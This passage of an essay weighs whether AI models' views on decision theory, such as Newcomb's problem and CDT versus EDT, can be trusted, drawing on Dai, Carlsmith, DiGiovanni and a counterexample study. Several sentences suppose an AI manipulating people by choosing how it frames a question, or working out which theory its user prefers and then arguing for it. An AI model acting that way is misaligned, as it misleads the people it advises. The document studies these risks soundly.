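Agreement among models that CDT is wrong is evidence against it only if they would have been less likely to agree on this had CDT been right. Suppose a capable model would reject CDT with probability 0.9 if CDT is wrong and 0.2 if CDT is right. Learning that one such model rejects CDT should multiply our odds that CDT is wrong by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Seven models that reached this view independently would multiply the odds by more than 37,000.

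If the other six had copied the first, all seven together would still give a factor of only 4.5. And if the first had learned its view from one-sided text, it might have answered against CDT with a probability of 0.8 even if CDT were right. The factor would then be 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. We also can't count the 100 samples in which Fable named FDT as 100 witnesses. They show that the model answers one question consistently, and asking it another thousand times would not make the answer more likely to be true.

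Nobody knows which of these figures is closest to the truth. Estimating the 0.2 would require knowing how often capable models converge on false answers to conceptual questions. Without that knowledge, people tend to rely on the view they already hold. Someone who is sure that CDT is wrong can see the trend as models becoming less confused, while a committed two-boxer can see it as the result of training that introduces the same error into successive models. If there is no fact about which theory is right, as Soto suspects, the agreement isn't evidence for any theory, though it would still help predict what the models will do.

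Researchers could make the models' agreement more informative by removing discussions of Newcomb-like problems from the training text of several models, then explaining the problems to them from scratch. If the more capable models still rejected CDT, they couldn't have learned to do so from those discussions. They would still have learned from a lot of human writing about luck, promises and prediction, so they would not be fully independent.

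An easier test would reuse questions like the one about the two DUPOC programs. If stronger models converged on the right answers even when their training text favoured the wrong ones, we would have some reason to think that capability helps models avoid common mistakes, at least where a proof can settle the question.

A strong model might also give a new argument for the theory it prefers. People could then examine the argument itself, and its quality would not depend on how many other models agreed with it.

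## Can an AI be trusted for how it reasons when its answer cannot be checked?

People often accept an answer they can't check because they trust how someone reached it. If an AI gave an argument for EDT that was too long or too subtle for anyone to follow, its users might want to accept the conclusion for the same reason. But AIs have no more of a track record on Newcomb's problem than decision theorists do, so users would have to judge whether the AI reasons well about such questions, and people disagree about whether anyone can judge that yet.

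### Knowing good philosophy when we see it

Wei Dai thinks we can't trust an AI on the basis of its reasoning, because we don't understand what good philosophical reasoning consists of. His 2019 forum post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. Mathematicians can end a dispute with a proof, but philosophers may go on finding new arguments indefinitely. Dai compares them to a theoretical computer that can change its earlier output. It solves a problem if it eventually settles on the correct output, but an observer never knows whether the current output is final. In 2020, 73% of decision theorists favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but on Dai's comparison, nobody can tell whether they will later change their answer.

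Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose new arguments, evaluate existing ones, and do both differently depending on what they have already considered. The judge that researchers trained on expert ratings of critiques imitates only the evaluation. Dai thinks evaluation may not be too difficult to imitate, and that a developer could then search for the arguments the judge rates highest. But he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts is safe. For example, a judge trained on everything philosophers wrote before 2009 might have rated objections to CDT and EDT perfectly without proposing an updateless theory.

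AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* treats philosophical reasoning as the ability to break a subject into valid higher-level concepts, and proposes formalising the algorithms that do this. In decision theory, such an algorithm would have to decide whether an agent should evaluate an act, a policy or a mathematical function. Supporters of CDT, UDT and FDT would each say that their own theory uses the valid concept.

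Dai may be asking for too much, since people recognised good mathematics long before anyone formalised the idea of a proof. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy differs much less from other sciences than most people believe. If he is right, the abilities that make an AI good at mathematics might also make it good at philosophy. But mathematicians could test their sense of a good argument against results that everyone could check, which decision theorists can't do for Newcomb's problem.

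A commenter on another of Dai's posts, *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), argued that philosophers also need regular feedback from reality. The commenter expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify. Running a company might well improve someone's practical judgement, but it's hard to see how it would help them decide whether to one-box. The commenter also suspected that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and Dai accepts that this is possible.

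### Reasoning as we would on reflection

Even if there is no correct way to reason about a question, people might want an AI to reason in their way. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that developers should aim for this. On his account, philosophers extend concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, adjusting their intuitions and general principles until the two fit together. People learned the concept of "rational choice", for example, from choices that nobody had predicted, and in Newcomb's problem they have to apply it to a choice that somebody has predicted. People can care whether an AI extends the concept in a way they would endorse on reflection, even if no way of extending it is objectively correct.

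Carlsmith argues that an AI must be both capable of this kind of philosophy and disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable by default, because a superintelligence would know how humans would extend their concepts. He considers disposition the main problem. An AI could predict exactly what we would conclude about Newcomb's problem after years of thought and still use some other standard for its own choices.

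He doesn't think that people must settle decision theory before they build advanced AI. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to see that killing everyone is undesirable, and it can often ask when it is unsure about something subtler. But he mentions decision theory as an issue where the wrong approach could be catastrophic, because of how it might affect conflicts and negotiations.

Asking doesn't always work, either. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation, where an AI may foresee that people's answers will depend on how it presents the question. The same could happen if an AI asked the charitable foundation whether to cooperate with distant agents. If the AI predicted that the foundation would say yes if it started with the twin prisoner's dilemma and no if it started with the kitten, it would determine the answer by choosing where to start.

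An AI's answer may also depend on whose reflection it should follow. Most decision theorists two-box, while users of the LessWrong forum overwhelmingly one-box, and more reflection might not change either group's mind. Carlsmith accepts that people may differ in this way and compares it to the question of whose values an AI should have. An AI could therefore fully meet his standard while recommending one-boxing to one client and two-boxing to another.

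Dai makes a more basic objection in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026). He argues that humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easily swayed by plausible arguments, so they can't safely oversee powerful AIs or serve as the standard for them. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he adds that an AI that accepts correction from humans would often be corrected by people who are wrong about very important matters. The philosopher Toby Ord, who is sympathetic to Dai's view, replied that he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. It could mean that we fall short of what we would conclude after much better reflection, and Carlsmith could agree with that. But if it means that we fall short of a truth that doesn't depend on our reflection, an AI could reason exactly as we would and still be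 wrong.

### Competence by default

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer, is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a personal guest post published by the research organisation Forethought. The writer estimates about a 60% chance that people could ever create AIs able to answer the major moral questions correctly, at least in principle. Evolution gave our ancestors a general ability to reason, even though it didn't reward them for solving Newcomb's problem. People have used this ability to learn things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. AI developers are likely to aim at clear thinking much more directly than evolution did, so their systems might become better philosophers than we are. These systems could also work quickly, because philosophy needs few experiments.

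This argument is most convincing where people already agree. Almost nobody doubts that the distant stars exist, but philosophers using the same general ability to reason disagree about Newcomb's problem, and AIs with more of that ability might disagree too. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that reflection may only make a reasoner's beliefs more coherent, in which case a reasoner who starts with mistaken beliefs stays mistaken.

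The essay also describes a plan for improving the odds, in which human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the conclusions the philosophers favour. AIs that do well then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan requires each grader to recognise philosophy that is better than its own. Even if graders usually can, mistakes could accumulate. If each generation had an independent 95% chance of passing on good standards, those standards would have only about a 60% chance of lasting ten generations. In a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse, one of its researchers, doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

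Carl Shulman proposed another plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising. Developers would train several AIs to follow different rules of reasoning, see which did best on questions with verifiable answers, such as forecasts, and then trust those AIs on questions whose answers can't be checked. For example, one AI might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to simple general principles. If they forecast equally well but disagreed about Newcomb's problem, we couldn't use their records to choose between their answers. If one forecast better, we would still have to assume that its way of reasoning also works for decision theory. Tests by Cooper and colleagues in 2025 give some reason to doubt that assumption. Developers train extended thinking mainly on checkable problems, and it hardly improved how well models judged arguments.

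### Two copies discuss acausal trade

In *Clarifying ‘wisdom’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, DiGiovanni (2025) questions that assumption with an imagined dialogue. Two copies of an aligned AI have mastered every subject in which they can get objective feedback, and must decide what to do about acausal trade. One puts a probability of 0.213 on distant superintelligences who love making pointy shapes reaching decisions in a similar way. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind this number. The first answers that the principles have worked before, and the second objects that such principles *define* what counts as working. They decide to look up their developers' views and idealise them, but can't say what "idealise" means.

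DiGiovanni worries that an AI could be harmless and very capable but start from attitudes to decision theory or rational belief that we would reject on reflection. Those attitudes would then shape its successors' decisions. For example, an AI might commit to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the start, and define "wise" in terms of its current method of assigning prior probabilities. It would then be committed to that method even if it later decided the method was mistaken.

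The problem remains even when people agree on a theory. Two supporters of EDT might disagree about what it means to "decide to cooperate" with distant agents. One may take it to mean a single cooperative act, and the other a commitment to cooperate with everyone who makes the same commitment. The foundation could at least ask its AI which of these it was recommending before agreeing to either.

Carlsmith thinks people only need to take the next few steps well, and can leave many philosophical questions until they have better help. That is reasonable for questions people can return to, but less reassuring for commitments they can't take back. Under DiGiovanni's proposal, people would try to work out the right attitudes in advance, but they have starting points too, and no better way of verifying them. DiGiovanni leaves open how much of this work people should do now.

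### When reflection leads to different theories

Suppose one AI starts out confident that agents should ignore whatever they can't affect, and another starts out equally confident that agents who foreseeably end up poorer have chosen badly. Both read everything on Newcomb's problem and remove every contradiction from their views. The first may end up with causal decision theory and the second with evidential decision theory, without either having made an error that the other could demonstrate.

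Both AIs could still have reasoned well in a limited sense. Each could state the other's case in terms its supporters would accept, and identify the premise on which they disagree. Each could also have changed its mind only for reasons it would still accept after learning what had persuaded it, not because of flattery or misleadingly chosen examples. Such an AI would be a useful adviser because it could tell the foundation that its recommendation depends on treating choices as evidence, and the foundation could then decide whether to accept that premise.

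Commenters under Dai's 2026 post disagreed about whether an answer can still be wrong if someone reached it by a process they endorse. One imagined someone trying to factorise an enormous number. After a hundred years of computing by the best available method, they have found only the factors 2 and 7, and conclude that the rest is prime. They are wrong, even though they fully endorsed the method. Another commenter replied that a number has the same factors however anyone looks for them, whereas a person's true values may just be whatever they reach by a process they endorse. In Soto's view, decision theory is more like values than factorisation.

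Even if he is right, it would be worrying if the theory an AI favoured depended on the order in which it read the arguments. Researchers could test this by giving many copies of a model the same arguments in different orders, then recording which theory each copy favours after reflection. If the copies that read about the kitten first mostly favoured CDT and the others mostly favoured EDT, the arguments alone wouldn't explain the result.

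Researchers could also vary the starting point by training one copy of a model to favour CDT and another to favour EDT, then letting both reflect on the same material. If the copies came to agree, this would be more informative than ordinary agreement between models, because they would have started on opposite sides. But they might only have drifted back to the view they shared before the extra training. The researchers could check for this by including questions with provable answers that the original model got wrong. If both copies returned to the original wrong answers, their agreement about Newcomb's problem would be weak evidence for their answer.

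### The Counterexample Game

Reflection is only worth testing in this way if models can improve a view by criticising it. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) studied this in *The Counterexample Game*, starting with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a game is an activity done for fun". One instance of a model gave a counterexample to the definition, another revised the definition, and the process was repeated. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for 10 rounds. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash alternated at random for 50 rounds.

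Five people (the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy) judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples without knowing which round they came from. On average, they judged 32% valid, while Opus judged 60% valid. When Opus accepted a counterexample, a human rater rejected it slightly more than half the time. All five people accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Opus also accepted a counterexample that relied on children's make-believe being a game even without fixed rules. It cited psychologists and game theorists in support, but four of the five people said such play isn't a game.

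The human raters often disagreed with one another too, with pairs agreeing on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples. Opus agreed with the majority on 68%, so it wasn't judging at random, but it accepted far too many counterexamples by the raters' standards.

More rounds didn't help much. Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus, which also graded the definitions, rated them modestly more accurate after the first two rounds and no better after that. The share of counterexamples that it judged valid fell from 48% to 9%, and people would probably have accepted even fewer. Letting the models see the earlier rounds made little difference. In the 10-round version, the requirement that an expert understand principles as well as have knowledge was added and dropped about four times per run.

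Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the game, so we don't know whether humans would have done better over the same number of rounds. Some concepts may also have no exact definition, as Wittgenstein argued about games. Newer models might do better, but the experiment gives a reason to be careful with an AI that says its view has survived fifty rounds of criticism, because most of the criticisms may have been bad.

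The revisions need checking as well. The models' longer definitions became more and more like lists, even though the researchers had told them not to merely list exceptions. An AI defending CDT could respond to the twin prisoner's dilemma by adding "unless the other player is your copy", and to the next problem by adding another exception. It would have an answer to every objection but no explanation of why the exceptions belong together. People also disagree about which counterexamples are valid in decision theory, since one-boxers think Newcomb's problem is a counterexample to CDT and two-boxers don't.

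### Checks on the process

Developers can still look for signs that an AI reasons badly. One check uses questions that people argue about informally until somebody proves the answer, such as how two programs will behave when they can read each other's code. A developer could record an AI's probabilities and reasons while the questions are open, then score them as proofs appear. If the AI gave 80% confidence to its answers on 50 questions and was right about 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to expose serious overconfidence. However, the check only covers questions that have an agreed method for settling them, so DiGiovanni's two AIs would pass it easily and still not know what to do about acausal trade.

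Another check is whether an AI's answer depends on things that nobody considers relevant, such as the names in a story or whether the person asking sounds like a one-boxer. The developer should also make relevant changes, because a system that always answers "one box" would pass every test of irrelevant ones. An AI that claims to follow EDT, for instance, should two-box when the predictor is no better than a coin toss. The developer could also compare the AI's reasons across conversations, since it might defend one-boxing every time but appeal to average winnings in one conversation and to a logical link with the predictor in another.

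As with other consistency checks, the person running the test shouldn't assume that a change is irrelevant when decision theories disagree about whether it matters, as they do about making the opaque box in Newcomb's problem transparent. An AI could also learn to ignore the framings in the test without reasoning any better about anything else.

Carlsmith hopes that transparency tools will help people evaluate whether AIs reason in ways they trust. Such a tool might reveal that a model first worked out which theory its user preferred and then looked for arguments for it, which would be a good reason to discount its answer. But if the model had sincerely reasoned from average winnings to one-boxing, we could see every step and still not know whether average winnings are what matters.

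The developer could also check whether independently trained systems reach the same conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog would treat agreement as evidence that the systems were finding the truth, though systems that learned from the same human writing may share its mistakes. A commenter under Dai's 2019 post suggested a weaker test. Researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and check whether each finds the others' answers acceptable, even if it would have answered differently. For example, an AI that follows CDT might consider a small gift to distant civilisations' causes wasteful but tolerable, while strongly opposing an irrevocable commitment.

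Dai replied that such a test could easily miss an error because nobody knew to look for it, and that there may be whole classes of philosophical problems that people haven't discovered yet. Something similar has happened in decision theory. Before Newcomb devised his problem, anyone comparing the rules we now call CDT and EDT on everyday choices would have found that they nearly always agreed.
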